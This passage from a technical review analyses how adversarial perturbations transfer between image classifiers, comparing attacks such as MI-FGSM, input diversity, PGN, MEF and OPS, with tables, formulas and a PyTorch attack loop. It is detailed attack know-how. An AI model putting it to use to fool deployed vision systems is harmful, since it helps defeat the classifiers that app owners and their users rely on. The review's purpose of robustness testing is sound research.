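| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 97.0% | 62.0% | 36% |
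| DeiT-S | Transformer | 94.0% | 63.0% | 33% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 95.9% | 65.2% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 93.7% | 69.5% | 26% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 94.5% | 71.6% | 24% |

Two recent convolutional networks resisted transferred attacks about as well as transformers did. ConvNeXt lost only slightly more of its accuracy than the transformers, and in Awad and colleagues' experiment EfficientNetV2-L resisted perturbations from MobileNetV2 as well as ViT-B/16 did. An attacker who knows only that the target is convolutional therefore can't count on good transfer from MobileNetV2.

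These two networks are also very accurate, so accuracy itself might predict resistance. Among Awad and colleagues' eight targets, the correlation between clean accuracy and the share lost to attacks made on MobileNetV2 was −0.94. But the pattern doesn't hold in the table above, where ResNet-50 was more accurate than either MLP-Mixer and lost far more. Accuracy, size, training method and year of design tend to rise together, so a handful of public models can't show which of them matters.

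Attacks seem to lose less of their success when transferred from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks built on VGG-16 fooled three convolutional targets about 93% of the time and three transformers about 64%. For attacks built on ViT-B, the rates were 85% and 90%. Switching to the other type of architecture therefore lowered the success rate by about 29 points for VGG-16 but only about five for ViT-B. These figures need some caution, because the same table gives nearly identical numbers for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 under another attack, which looks like a copying error.

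Awad and colleagues' results support this. The seven convolutional targets lost an average of 47% of their clean accuracy to attacks made with ViT-Tiny, not much less than the 53% they lost to attacks made with MobileNetV2. Against ViT-B/16, MobileNetV2's attacks caused less than half the loss that ViT-Tiny's did. For someone who doesn't know the target's architecture, a small transformer could be the safer surrogate.

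### The two directions of a pair

Attacks that transfer well from one model to another may not transfer well in the other direction. The next table shows the net loss from the same MI-FGSM results as a share of the target's clean accuracy, since clean accuracy differs between models.

| Other model | Its perturbations on MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2's perturbations on it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 82.3% | 78.9% |
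| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 71.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 69.5% | 36.1% |
| Inception v3 | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| Swin-B | 50.9% | 32.0% |

Between MobileNetV2 and the three older convolutional networks, attacks transfer about equally well in both directions, with a difference of no more than about five points. Attacks transfer better to MobileNetV2 than from it when the other model is ConvNeXt (by 33 points) or Swin-B (by 19). This could be partly because MobileNetV2 is an easier target in general. Perturbations from Swin-B also did more damage to MobileNetV2 than to ViT-B/16, another transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 70.6%.

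Because transfer is asymmetric, perturbations made on a company's newer model might easily fool MobileNetV2 even if perturbations made on MobileNetV2 barely affect the newer model. A robustness test of MobileNetV2 should therefore include at least one modern surrogate, such as ConvNeXt, even if the app's developers consider only small networks comparable.

Model size doesn't clearly limit transfer. MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million parameters, yet ResNet152, with 60.4 million, lost 60% of its clean accuracy to perturbations made on it. EfficientNetV2-L, with 119 million, lost only 28%, but so did the smaller ViT-B/16, with 86.6 million. Awad and colleagues used only small surrogates, so they didn't test whether large ones work better against small targets. In the MI-FGSM results, perturbations made on VGG-19 did more damage to MobileNetV2 than those made on ResNet-50, while those made on Inception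 v3, which is nearly as large as ResNet-50, did much less. Architecture and training again seem to matter more than the number of parameters.

### The 306 pairs of 2018

Su and colleagues were the first to compare transfer between ImageNet models on a large scale. They used each of 18 models as a surrogate against the other 17, for a total of 306 pairs, using photographs from a common set of 1,000. They left out images that a model had misclassified before the attack. The 18 models included three versions of the original MobileNet, but not MobileNetV2 or any transformers.

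Some of their findings have held up. FGSM transferred at least as well as I-FGSM, and fewer steps usually gave better transfer. The Carlini–Wagner attack transferred worst, as expected of an attack that minimizes the perturbation. Perturbations made on most models worked well only on other models in the same family. I-FGSM's transfer rate was close to 100% between models of different depths within the VGG, ResNet or DenseNet family.

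However, Su and colleagues obtained that last figure with a very large perturbation budget, an ε of 0.3. If this is on the 0-to-1 scale, as their formulas suggest, it equals 76.5/255, almost five times the 16/255 used in later benchmarks. Even their smallest reported budget for I-FGSM, 0.1, would be 25.5/255. Perturbations this large may cause some of the errors by damaging the image rather than by exploiting a weakness that the two models share.

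Su and colleagues also found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 were by far the best surrogates and recommended them as a starting point for transfer attacks, though they cautioned that the best model family can change with the attack. The newer MI-FGSM results don't support the recommendation, since VGG-19 was worse than MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 against transformers and MLP-Mixers. VGG-19 was the best of the older surrogates against MobileNetV2, but by only five or six points.

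Their clearest example of asymmetry was that perturbations transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but not from Inception-v2 to VGG-16. In the newer results, VGG-19 and Inception v3 each lost about 58% or 59% of their clean accuracy to perturbations from the other. The two experiments used different attacks, perturbation budgets and exact models, so the findings don't contradict each other, but an asymmetry measured in one experiment may not hold for similar models.

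Su and colleagues also tested transfer between networks that take images of different sizes. They found that resizing an adversarial example could greatly reduce its success, so they cropped it for networks with smaller inputs and added a white border for those with larger inputs. This preserves the perturbation but can remove part of the object or change the scene, which could itself cause errors.

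### Transfer measured against a query-based attack

A success rate at a fixed budget doesn't show whether transfer is an efficient attack. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) compared transfer with the alternatives in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*. They tested 48 ImageNet models, each as both surrogate and target, on 100 photographs that all 48 classified correctly.

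For each photograph, they crafted a perturbation on the surrogate and kept only its direction. They found the shortest distance along that direction at which the target misclassified the photograph. This favours the transfer attack, because a real attacker would need a few queries to find that distance. They measured distance as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the 0-to-255 scale.

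Write S for the average distance that the transferred perturbations need, W for the average under the best white-box attack on the target, and Q for the average under a query-based attack that sees only the target's labels and makes 2,000 queries. The transfer score is:

score = (Q − S) / (Q − W)

A score of 1 means transfer works as well as a white-box attack, and 0 means it works only as well as the query-based attack. For example, if W is 0.2 and Q is 10, transferred perturbations with an average distance of 5 score 0.51. At an average distance of 12, they score −0.20, and the attacker would have done better by querying the target.

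When surrogates from the target's own family were excluded, all three transfer attacks that Maho and colleagues tested had an average score below zero. An attacker who could pick the best single surrogate scored between 0 and 0.5. Picking the best surrogate separately for each photograph raised the score to about 0.5. Even then, the transferred perturbation is much larger than the white-box one, as the example with a distance of 5 shows.

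On one of their targets, a transformer called CoaT-Lite Small, the white-box attack fooled the model on half the images at a distance of 0.19, while the query-based attack needed 9.7. A randomly chosen surrogate had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query-based attack. A perturbation with an L∞ budget of 16/255 can have a root-mean-square size of up to 16, so it can succeed at a distance where a query-based attack would also have worked. Transfer still needs few queries or none, which is an advantage if the target's owner limits or monitors them.

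Similar architectures did much better. Maho and colleagues cite scores close to 0.7 for the MobileNetV2 family and for ReXNet, another family of compact networks. The match within a family appears stronger here than in Awad and colleagues' experiment, probably because the MobileNetV2 versions in this test, which had different widths and depths, are much closer to one another than MobileNetV2 is to MobileNetV3.

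There were exceptions here too. EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate for the large version of MixNet, another compact network, than the medium version was. Attacks made on ConViT transferred exceptionally well to Twins, although the two transformers have very different designs. A distilled version of PiT, trained to imitate another model, was a good surrogate for every target, while DPN68b, a convolutional network, was always a bad one.

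Transfer also depended on the photograph. Among the many surrogates, the best one overall was not the best for about 40% of images. An average transfer rate from MobileNetV2 can therefore combine images on which the attack works almost as well as a white-box attack with others on which it hardly works. The study used only 100 photographs, chosen because every model classified them correctly, so it is better evidence of the differences between surrogates than of the exact transfer rate on ordinary images.

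### At 8/255 and 4/255

Nearly all the figures above are for budgets of 16/255 or more, and transfer falls as the budget shrinks. Su and colleagues saw it rise steadily as they increased ε from 0.1 to 0.3. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) compares 8/255 and 16/255 directly, using PGD on DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, and a dataset of flower photographs. Its success rates on three targets were:

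| Target | At 16/255 | At 8/255 | Share of the success rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28.8% | 22.4% | 78% |
| Second | 41.3% | 31.3% | 76% |
| Third | 26.8% | 16.3% | 61% |

Halving the budget removed about a quarter to two-fifths of the successes. If MobileNetV2 behaved the same way, the 20 points that I-FGSM adds to its error at 16/255 would shrink to 12–16 points at 8/255, for a total error of about 26–29%. This is a rough guess, because the dataset and surrogate differed and the published rates may include errors on clean images.

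Maho and colleagues crafted perturbations with different values of ε, scaled them to the same distance, and found that the choice of ε made almost no difference to success. This helps explain the decline. The perturbations computed on the surrogate seem to point in roughly the same direction at each budget, so a smaller budget mostly just moves the image less far in that direction. Images that must move far to cross the target's decision boundary then stay correctly classified.

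At 4/255, the clean error could account for most of the reported success rate. If a plain attack added five percentage points to MobileNetV2's clean error of 13.1%, the success rate over all images would be 18.1%, and nearly three-quarters of that would be mistakes the model made without the attack.

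## Changing the attack to improve transfer

I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM on the surrogate but transfers worse to MobileNetV2 and the other models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Much of the research on transfer is aimed at removing this trade-off by changing how the attack computes or uses its gradients, without changing the surrogate.

The usual explanation for the trade-off is overfitting. Just as a model trained on a sample of images may do badly on new ones, an image whose pixels are fitted to one model may fail to fool others. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) describe I-FGSM as overfitting the surrogate and FGSM as underfitting it, because FGSM relies on a linear estimate that fails over large distances. With Inception v3 as their surrogate, FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%, while I-FGSM fooled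 Inception v3 on 100% and Inception v4 on 22.8%.

If the explanation is right, methods that prevent overfitting in training should also help an attack. One such method in training is to vary the images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a single formula for many of the attacks that do this:

maximize, over δ, the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

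The attacks differ mainly in the choice of T and in how many samples they use to estimate the average.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of the gradients and follows the sign of that total:

G_new = μ · G_old + g / ‖g‖₁

x_new = clip(x + α · sign(G_new))

Here g is the input gradient at the current image and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. The decay factor μ is normally 1, so old gradients keep their full weight. The attack becomes I-FGSM when μ = 0.

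Suppose an image has three pixel values and the first gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1). The gradient's absolute values sum to 1, so the total after one step is also (0.6, −0.3, 0.1). The attack therefore raises the first and third pixel values and lowers the second.

At the new image, the gradient is (−0.04, −0.10, −0.06). Dividing by the sum of 0.20 gives (−0.2, −0.5, −0.3), and adding this to the old total gives (0.4, −0.8, −0.2). The attack raises the first value again, lowers the second again and now lowers the third. I-FGSM would have lowered all three. With steps of 1.6/255, the changes after two steps are:

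| Attack | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0 | −3.2/255 | 0 |
| MI-FGSM | +3.2/255 | −3.2/255 | 0 |

Momentum kept the first value rising despite a weak signal in the other direction. Without the division, the second gradient would have counted for a fifth as much, and the third value would have risen twice.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, adding momentum to the attack raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% without reducing success on the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it raised the rate from 33.6% to 53.4% on MobileNetV2 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT. All of the benchmark's rates include the models' errors on clean images.

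A larger L2 norm can itself improve transfer, so the gain from momentum may not come only from less overfitting. In the example, the momentum perturbation has an L2 norm of 4.5/255 and the I-FGSM perturbation 3.2/255, because fewer reversals leave more pixels far from where they started. A fair test of the overfitting explanation would compare perturbations of equal L2 norm.

### Averaging over nearby images

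The gradient at a single image can depend on details of the surrogate that change a short distance away. Variance tuning reduces this dependence by sampling random points around the current image. It computes

V = (average gradient at the nearby points) − (gradient at the current image)

and adds V to the gradient at the next step. If V changed little between steps, the sum would be close to the average gradient of the neighbourhood. The usual settings are 20 points, each within 1.5ε of the current image. With ε at 16/255, the points can therefore be up to 24/255 away, farther than the perturbation itself can go. This raises success on MobileNetV2 to 66.9% and on ViT to 31.9%, but needs about 20 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM.

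Other attacks look for a flat maximum, a region where the loss is high and stays high when the pixels change slightly. If another model's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, an image on a narrow peak may lose its effect, while one in a flat region should keep it. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for the image whose lowest-loss neighbour still has as high a loss as possible. Finding that neighbour requires an inner attack at most steps, so RAP needs thousands of gradients per image.

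Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtract a penalty for steepness instead. Their attack, PGN, maximizes

L(x′) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖₂

at random points x′ near the current image. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Ge and colleagues approximate them by the difference between two ordinary gradients, one at x′ and one at a point x* a small step downhill from it. The gradient to follow then simplifies to

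(1 − c) · ∇L(x′) + c · ∇L(x*)

where c is λ divided by the length of the small step. They set c to 0.5, which makes this a plain average of the two gradients. With 20 random points and ten steps, PGN needs 400 gradients. It reaches 86.3% on MobileNetV2 and 50.1% on ViT.

Anyone reimplementing PGN should check the length of the downhill step. The published algorithm divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values before multiplying by 1.6/255. With 150,528 pixel values, this moves each value by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average, close to the limit of 32-bit precision, so the gradients before and after the step would be almost identical. Dividing by the average absolute value instead moves each value by 1.6/255 on average, which is presumably what Ge and colleagues meant.

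*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the attack that Wang and colleagues list as MEF. It maximizes the average loss over 20 nearby points minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. Before computing each gradient, it moves the point a short way towards lower loss, so that the attack raises the loss where it is low in the neighbourhood. It estimates this direction from gradients it has already computed, which keeps the total at about 200 gradients. MEF reaches 94.1% on MobileNetV2 and 68.4% on ViT, well above PGN, while using half as many gradients.

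Qiu and colleagues also measured how flatness relates to transfer for nine attacks on 100 images, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The loss slope in this table is the average change in loss per unit of distance from the adversarial image, so a lower slope means a flatter region.

| Attack | Loss slope | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.440 | 58.3% |
| Variance tuning | 0.349 | 79.3% |
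| RAP | 0.065 | 79.6% |
| PGN | 0.100 | 89.4% |
| MEF | 0.063 | 94.0% |

They report rank correlations between −0.87 and −1 for two measures of flatness and two surrogates, and conclude that flatness and transfer are very strongly linked. The individual results fit that conclusion less well. RAP's images lie in regions almost as flat as MEF's but transfer 14 points worse. They transfer no better than images from variance tuning, where the slope is five times as steep. Flatness probably helps, but it can't be the only reason these attacks work.

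*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks can settle in a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes. It proposes combining RAP's measure of flatness, which uses differences in loss, with PGN's, which uses the size of the gradient.

### Random resizing and padding

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) vary the image without computing any extra gradients. At each step, with probability p, their attack resizes the current image and places it at a random position on a larger black background. It then backpropagates through these operations to get the gradient for the image's pixels before resizing.

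They enlarged images of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 330 and padded them to 330 by 330, which allows more than 11,000 combinations of size and position. With p = 0.5, a ten-step attack uses about five of them. Each step computes only one gradient, but momentum accumulates gradients across steps. Parts of the gradient that depend on exact pixel alignment tend to cancel in the total, while parts that persist across sizes and positions build up.

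This may explain why the two methods work well together. Xie and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 15/255 and tried the images on Inception v4:

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| With input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% |

Each method alone added 21 or 22 points, and together they added 49. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the combination reaches 66.2% on MobileNetV2 and 27.5% on ViT. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding transferred best. However, Jiang and Chen found that random resizing makes transfer worse when the surrogate is adversarially trained.

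*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) gives a mathematical reason why random variation might help. It proves that adding Gaussian noise to the input limits how fast the averaged gradient can change as the image changes. A smoother gradient should depend less on quirks in the surrogate's decision boundary. The proof covers only the surrogate, so it doesn't guarantee that the smoother gradient will work better against another model.

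The combined attack takes only a few changes to the earlier PyTorch code. Here `resize_pad` is a function that applies the random transformation with probability p:

```
total = torch.zeros_like(image)
x_adv = image.clone()
for _ in range(10):
    x_adv.requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model((resize_pad(x_adv) - mean) / std)
    g = torch.autograd.grad(cross_entropy(logits, label), x_adv)[0]
    total = total + g / g.abs().mean(dim=(1, 2, 3), keepdim=True)
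    x_adv = x_adv.detach() + alpha * total.sign()
    x_adv = torch.max(torch.min(x_adv, image + eps), image - eps)
    x_adv = x_adv.clamp(0, 1)
```

The code divides each image's gradient by its mean absolute value instead of the sum of its absolute values, which gives the same signs because every image has the same number of values. If the code used a single mean for the whole batch, the photographs with the largest gradients would determine the scale for all the others.

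### Shifting and dimming the image

An attacker could also average the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image. The translation-invariant method (TIM) approximates this by computing one gradient per step and blurring it with a Gaussian filter before taking the sign. Averaging over shifts is the same as blurring the gradient if shifting the image shifts its gradient, which is roughly true in a convolutional network.

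If three neighbouring gradient values are 3, −1 and 2, a filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the middle value from −1 to 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack raises the middle pixel instead of lowering it. Filtering makes the perturbation smoother, with fewer changes of sign between neighbouring pixels.

Blurring the gradient with TIM does little good on standard models. Adding TIM to MI-FGSM lowered the success rate on MobileNetV2 from 53.4% to 46.9% and left the rate on ViT almost unchanged, at 15.3%. Adding it to Qiu and colleagues' attack also lowered the share of images made on Inception v3 that fooled a ResNet-50, from 88.2% to 83.4%. Researchers use TIM mainly against defended models.

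The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages the gradient over copies of the image dimmed by dividing all pixel values by 1, 2, 4 and so on. A classifier usually gives a moderately dimmed photograph the same label, so each copy acts as a slightly different model for the same task. SIM reaches 64.4% on MobileNetV2 and 24.5% on ViT. Admix also blends a small amount of a photograph from another class into each copy, and reaches 77.7% and 32.5%.

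Momentum integrated gradients (MIG), the attack that Awad and colleagues used from MobileNetV2, is closer to SIM than its name suggests. Integrated gradients are a method for estimating how much each pixel contributes to a model's decision. With a black image as the baseline, the contribution of pixel value xᵢ is

xᵢ × the average of ∂F(t·x)/∂xᵢ as t goes from 0 to 1

where F is the model's score for the true class. Each t·x is a dimmed copy of the image. Because xᵢ is never negative, multiplying by it doesn't change the sign, except that it gives zero for a black pixel. At a single step, the attack therefore follows nearly the same signs as an average over dimmed copies. The benchmark results agree, with 63.7% on MobileNetV2 and 24.8% on ViT, each within a point of SIM.

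*Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023), which introduced MIG, attributes MIG's success to integrated gradients looking similar on different models, so that the attack draws attention away from the main object in all of them. Its example compares two transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-B. When transferring from a ResNet-50 to ViT, MIG does slightly worse than random resizing with momentum, which needs only one gradient per step.

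### Transforming parts of the image

Newer attacks apply different transformations to different regions of the image. The structure-invariant attack (SIA) cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one separately. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) rearranges and rotates the blocks, and DeCoWA warps the image elastically. Unlike shifting or resizing the whole image, these transformations change how the object's parts relate to one another, so the perturbation has to fool the surrogate under many different arrangements.

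| Attack | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 66.2% | 27.5% |
| SIA | 92.7% | 50.0% |
| BSR | 95.6% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 97.7% | 59.8% |
| L2T | 94.2% | 63.2% |

L2T chooses its transformations during the attack. It gives each available operation a probability, and at every step it samples combinations of operations, updates the image, and then adjusts the probabilities (*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, 2024). *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) instead varies parts of the perturbation to keep the attack from following a single gradient path into a poor maximum.

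*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPS, which has the highest untargeted success rates among these attacks. At each step, OPS samples random points near the image, applies several randomly chosen transformations to each, and averages all the gradients. The transformations include resizing, dimming, common data augmentations and chains of these. OPS fools MobileNetV2 on 98.6% of images and ViT on 90.6%.

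Guo and colleagues treat each transformation as a new model near the surrogate, and argue that the target models also lie nearby. But they measure distance only by comparing the models' average losses, so two models that make completely different mistakes can count as close. Their argument is therefore a weak reason to expect transfer between a particular pair of models, and the evidence for OPS is its measured success.

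### Attacking the features inside the network

The final layer turns an image's features into scores for a particular set of classes. Earlier layers respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, which different models are more likely to share. Some attacks therefore replace the cross-entropy loss with one computed at an intermediate layer. The simplest version maximizes

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

where F(x) is the layer's output. This treats every feature as equally important. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) instead computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each feature, averages it over copies of the image with random parts masked, and uses the averages as weights w. It then minimizes the sum of w · F(x + δ), which suppresses features that support the true class and strengthens those that count against it. Masking helps to remove weights that depend on a detail of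 one image.

Later attacks mostly refine the weights. BFA computes them from images produced partway through an iterative attack, and reaches 92.3% on MobileNetV2 and 52.7% on ViT. P2FA instead perturbs the features several times, then finds pixels that produce the perturbed features. It does better on MobileNetV2 (97.6%) but worse on ViT (43.7%). This may be because some of the features it attacks in ResNet-50 are common in convolutional networks but less important in transformers.

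### Computation against gain

The next table shows each attack's success rates in the benchmark and the number of gradients it needs per image. The gradient counts come from the attacks' usual settings and from Qiu and colleagues' comparison.

| Attack | Gradients per image | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 48.2% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 33.6% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 53.4% | 14.5% |
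| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 10 | 66.2% | 27.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 81.7% | 25.2% |
| Variance tuning | about 200 | 66.9% | 31.9% |
| MIG, 20 brightness levels | about 200 | 63.7% | 24.8% |
| MEF | about 200 | 94.1% | 68.4% |
| PGN | 400 | 86.3% | 50.1% |
| RAP | 2,500 or more | 85.9% | 23.8% |
| OPS | 20 to 9,010 | 98.6% | 90.6% |

EMI-FGSM averages gradients at 11 points along the direction of the previous step.

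Random resizing gives the most improvement for its computation, adding 13 points on both models with no extra gradients. Variance tuning needs 20 times as many gradients to reach almost the same rate on MobileNetV2, and the difference of less than a point could easily be due to chance with 1,000 images. RAP needs more than ten times as many gradients as MEF and does worse on both models, so more computation alone doesn't guarantee better transfer.

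A ten-step OPS attack with Nₑ random perturbations and Nₚ transformations of each needs 10 × (Nₑ × Nₚ + 1) gradients. Guo and colleagues tested values from 1 to 30 for both settings, so the total ranged from 20 to 9,010. Testers should report both settings with any OPS result, because the amount of computation can vary by a factor of about 450.

Several newer attacks did worse than older ones in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues single out AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which reached 49.0% and 58.5% on MobileNetV2, compared with 66.9% for variance tuning. AI-FGTM also did worse than plain MI-FGSM. Among attacks that transform the image, ATTA (52.0%), LPM (53.2%) and MaskBlock (59.6%) did worse than Xie and colleagues' 2018 resizing method. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the papers that introduced the newer attacks, where researchers often left out a strong older attack or compared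 an image transformation only with gradient methods.

Combining attacks gives less than the sum of their separate gains. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, images made on Inception v3 fooled a ResNet-50 67.4% of the time using random resizing with momentum, 88.2% using MEF alone, and 90.3% with the two combined. Once an attack averages over enough variation, adding another source of variation seems to help little.

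The size of the gains may also depend on the setup, since Jiang and Chen's ten attacks differed by less than four points on a standard ResNet-50. Before relying on a compute-intensive attack, testers should compare it with MI-FGSM and random resizing on the models they are using.

### Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because they have to make one chosen class score higher than all the others on a model whose scores the attacker can't see. Changes that push an image away from "Labrador retriever" on one model will often do the same on another, even if the two models then choose different wrong labels. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack transfers only if the second model also chooses the target label.

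The attack procedure otherwise changes little. For example, *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2024) combines a momentum update with random transformations and a second loss term computed on random image crops.

The choice of loss matters more than in an untargeted attack. With cross-entropy, the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class t is

(1 − p(t)) × [∇z(t) − a weighted average of the other classes' gradients]

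where the classes with the highest probabilities get the largest weights. The gradient nearly vanishes as p(t) approaches 1, which MI-FGSM's division by the gradient's size corrects until rounding errors take over. But the direction is still a problem, because the attack is mostly pushing t away from its strongest rival on the surrogate, which may not be the strongest rival on the target. The logit loss simply maximizes z(t). Its gradient has no factor that shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident, and it doesn't depend on the rivals.

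This may also explain why targeted attacks use hundreds of steps. The surrogate may classify the image as t after a few steps, but more steps can increase t's lead over the other classes, which gives the image a better chance on a model that scores the classes differently. More steps also let the attack average over more random transformations. At 1.6/255 per step, the 300 steps in Wang and colleagues' benchmark could move a pixel across its permitted range 15 times, so most of the later steps rearrange the perturbation without making it larger. Their benchmark doesn't vary the number of steps or isolate the effect of the loss, so it can't confirm either explanation.

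The results on MobileNetV2 vary enormously, again with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Designed for targeted attacks? | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | No | 100.0% | 88.6% | 41.5% |
| M3D | Yes | 88.5% | 79.8% | 32.5% |
| Everywhere Attack | Yes | 99.8% | 72.7% | 23.0% |
| Clean feature mixup | Yes | 99.1% | 62.9% | 21.6% |
| OPS | No | 84.4% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
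| BSR | No | 100.0% | 25.9% | 4.4% |
| Logit attack | Yes | 57.2% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| SU | Yes | 100.0% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| ILPD | No | 14.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

SU optimizes the perturbation on both the full image and a random crop. It always fools the surrogate but rarely fools MobileNetV2, a clear case of overfitting to the surrogate. Everywhere Attack builds the surrogate's input from many small regions of the image, so that the perturbation works whichever region a model relies on. Clean feature mixup blends features from unaltered images into the surrogate's intermediate layers during the attack. M3D trains a separate network to produce the perturbation.

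In Wang and colleagues' table, L2T beats Everywhere Attack on all eight standard models and averages 56.6% against 41.3% when defenses are included, although they describe Everywhere Attack as the best on nearly all models. They also say that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform the untargeted ones, but on MobileNetV2 the four designed for targeted attacks average 30.6%, compared with 35.7% for the five adapted from untargeted attacks. Their claim about Everywhere Attack would be correct if they meant only the transformations designed for targeted attacks.

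The measured rates are a better guide than the description, but L2T's result needs replicating. L2T was slightly behind BSR and DeCoWA on MobileNetV2 in the untargeted test, but more than 60 points ahead of both in the targeted test. Different settings could explain some of that gap. The logit attack's low transfer rate is also doubtful. A 300-step white-box attack on a standard ResNet-50 should succeed almost every time, but this one succeeded on only 57.2% of images, so the low transfer rate may come from a weak implementation or poor settings rather than from the logit loss.

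## Choosing, training and combining surrogate models

Changing the surrogate can improve transfer more than changing the attack. Jiang and Chen ran ten attacks on a standard ResNet-50, and the attacks' success rates against Swin-B differed by less than four percentage points. In another experiment, they replaced the standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist very small perturbations, which raised the success rate of a simple momentum attack by 47 points.

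### A little adversarial training

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon showed in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) that a small amount of adversarial training makes a model a much better surrogate, even though it also makes the model harder to fool. Their surrogates were ResNet-50s trained with L2 limits from 0 (a standard model) to 5. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose a random wrong class and ran a targeted attack with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. The attack combined momentum, random transformations, gradient blurring and the logit loss. The table gives some of the success rates in percent. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

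| Surrogate's L2 training limit | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0 | 22.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 52.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

An L2 limit of 0.1, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, allows a change of less than 0.07/255 in each. Training at that limit still more than doubled the success rate on MobileNetV2 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT.

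The experiment also varied the surrogate and the loss separately. On the standard ResNet-50, replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised targeted success on MobileNetV2 from 6.4% to 22.9%. Keeping cross-entropy but switching to the surrogate trained at 0.1 raised it from 6.4% to 32.1%. With the surrogate trained at 1, the two losses gave similar success rates (46.7% and 47.2%).

Springer and colleagues think that a slightly robust network relies on features that many other networks also use. To test this, for each of ten photographs, they altered 990 others so that the surrogate's last feature layer responded to them as if they were that photograph. They measured the cosine similarity between the target's features for each altered photograph and for the one it imitated. In MobileNetV2, the similarity rose from 0.431 with the standard surrogate to 0.517 at a limit of 0.1, then fell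 to 0.425 at a limit of 5. In ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.195, then fell to 0.086.

This pattern roughly matches the attack results, which supports the explanation, but the change in MobileNetV2 is small. Its features are never negative, so even unrelated photographs would have a positive similarity. The starting value of 0.431 is therefore a poor measure of how much the two networks share.

### How much training is best

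Jiang and Chen tested untargeted attacks with six published ResNet-50s that differ only in the L∞ budget used to train them. They ran a ten-step momentum attack at 16/255 on 500 photographs, with and without random resizing. The table gives success rates as percentages of all images.

| Training budget | Swin-B | Swin-B, with resizing | ViT-B | ViT-B, with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | 34.4 | 50.4 |
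| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 82.1 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | 78.8 | 71.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 62.6 | 52.9 |

Training at 0.5/255 more than doubled the success rate on both targets, but larger training budgets made the surrogate worse again. Against Swin-B, the model trained at 8/255 was only about three points better than the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 images. Springer and colleagues suggest that strongly trained networks ignore many features that standard networks use, so perturbations made on these networks don't change those features. The 8/255 model also had a much lower clean accuracy, 54.5% compared with 76.1% for the standard model.

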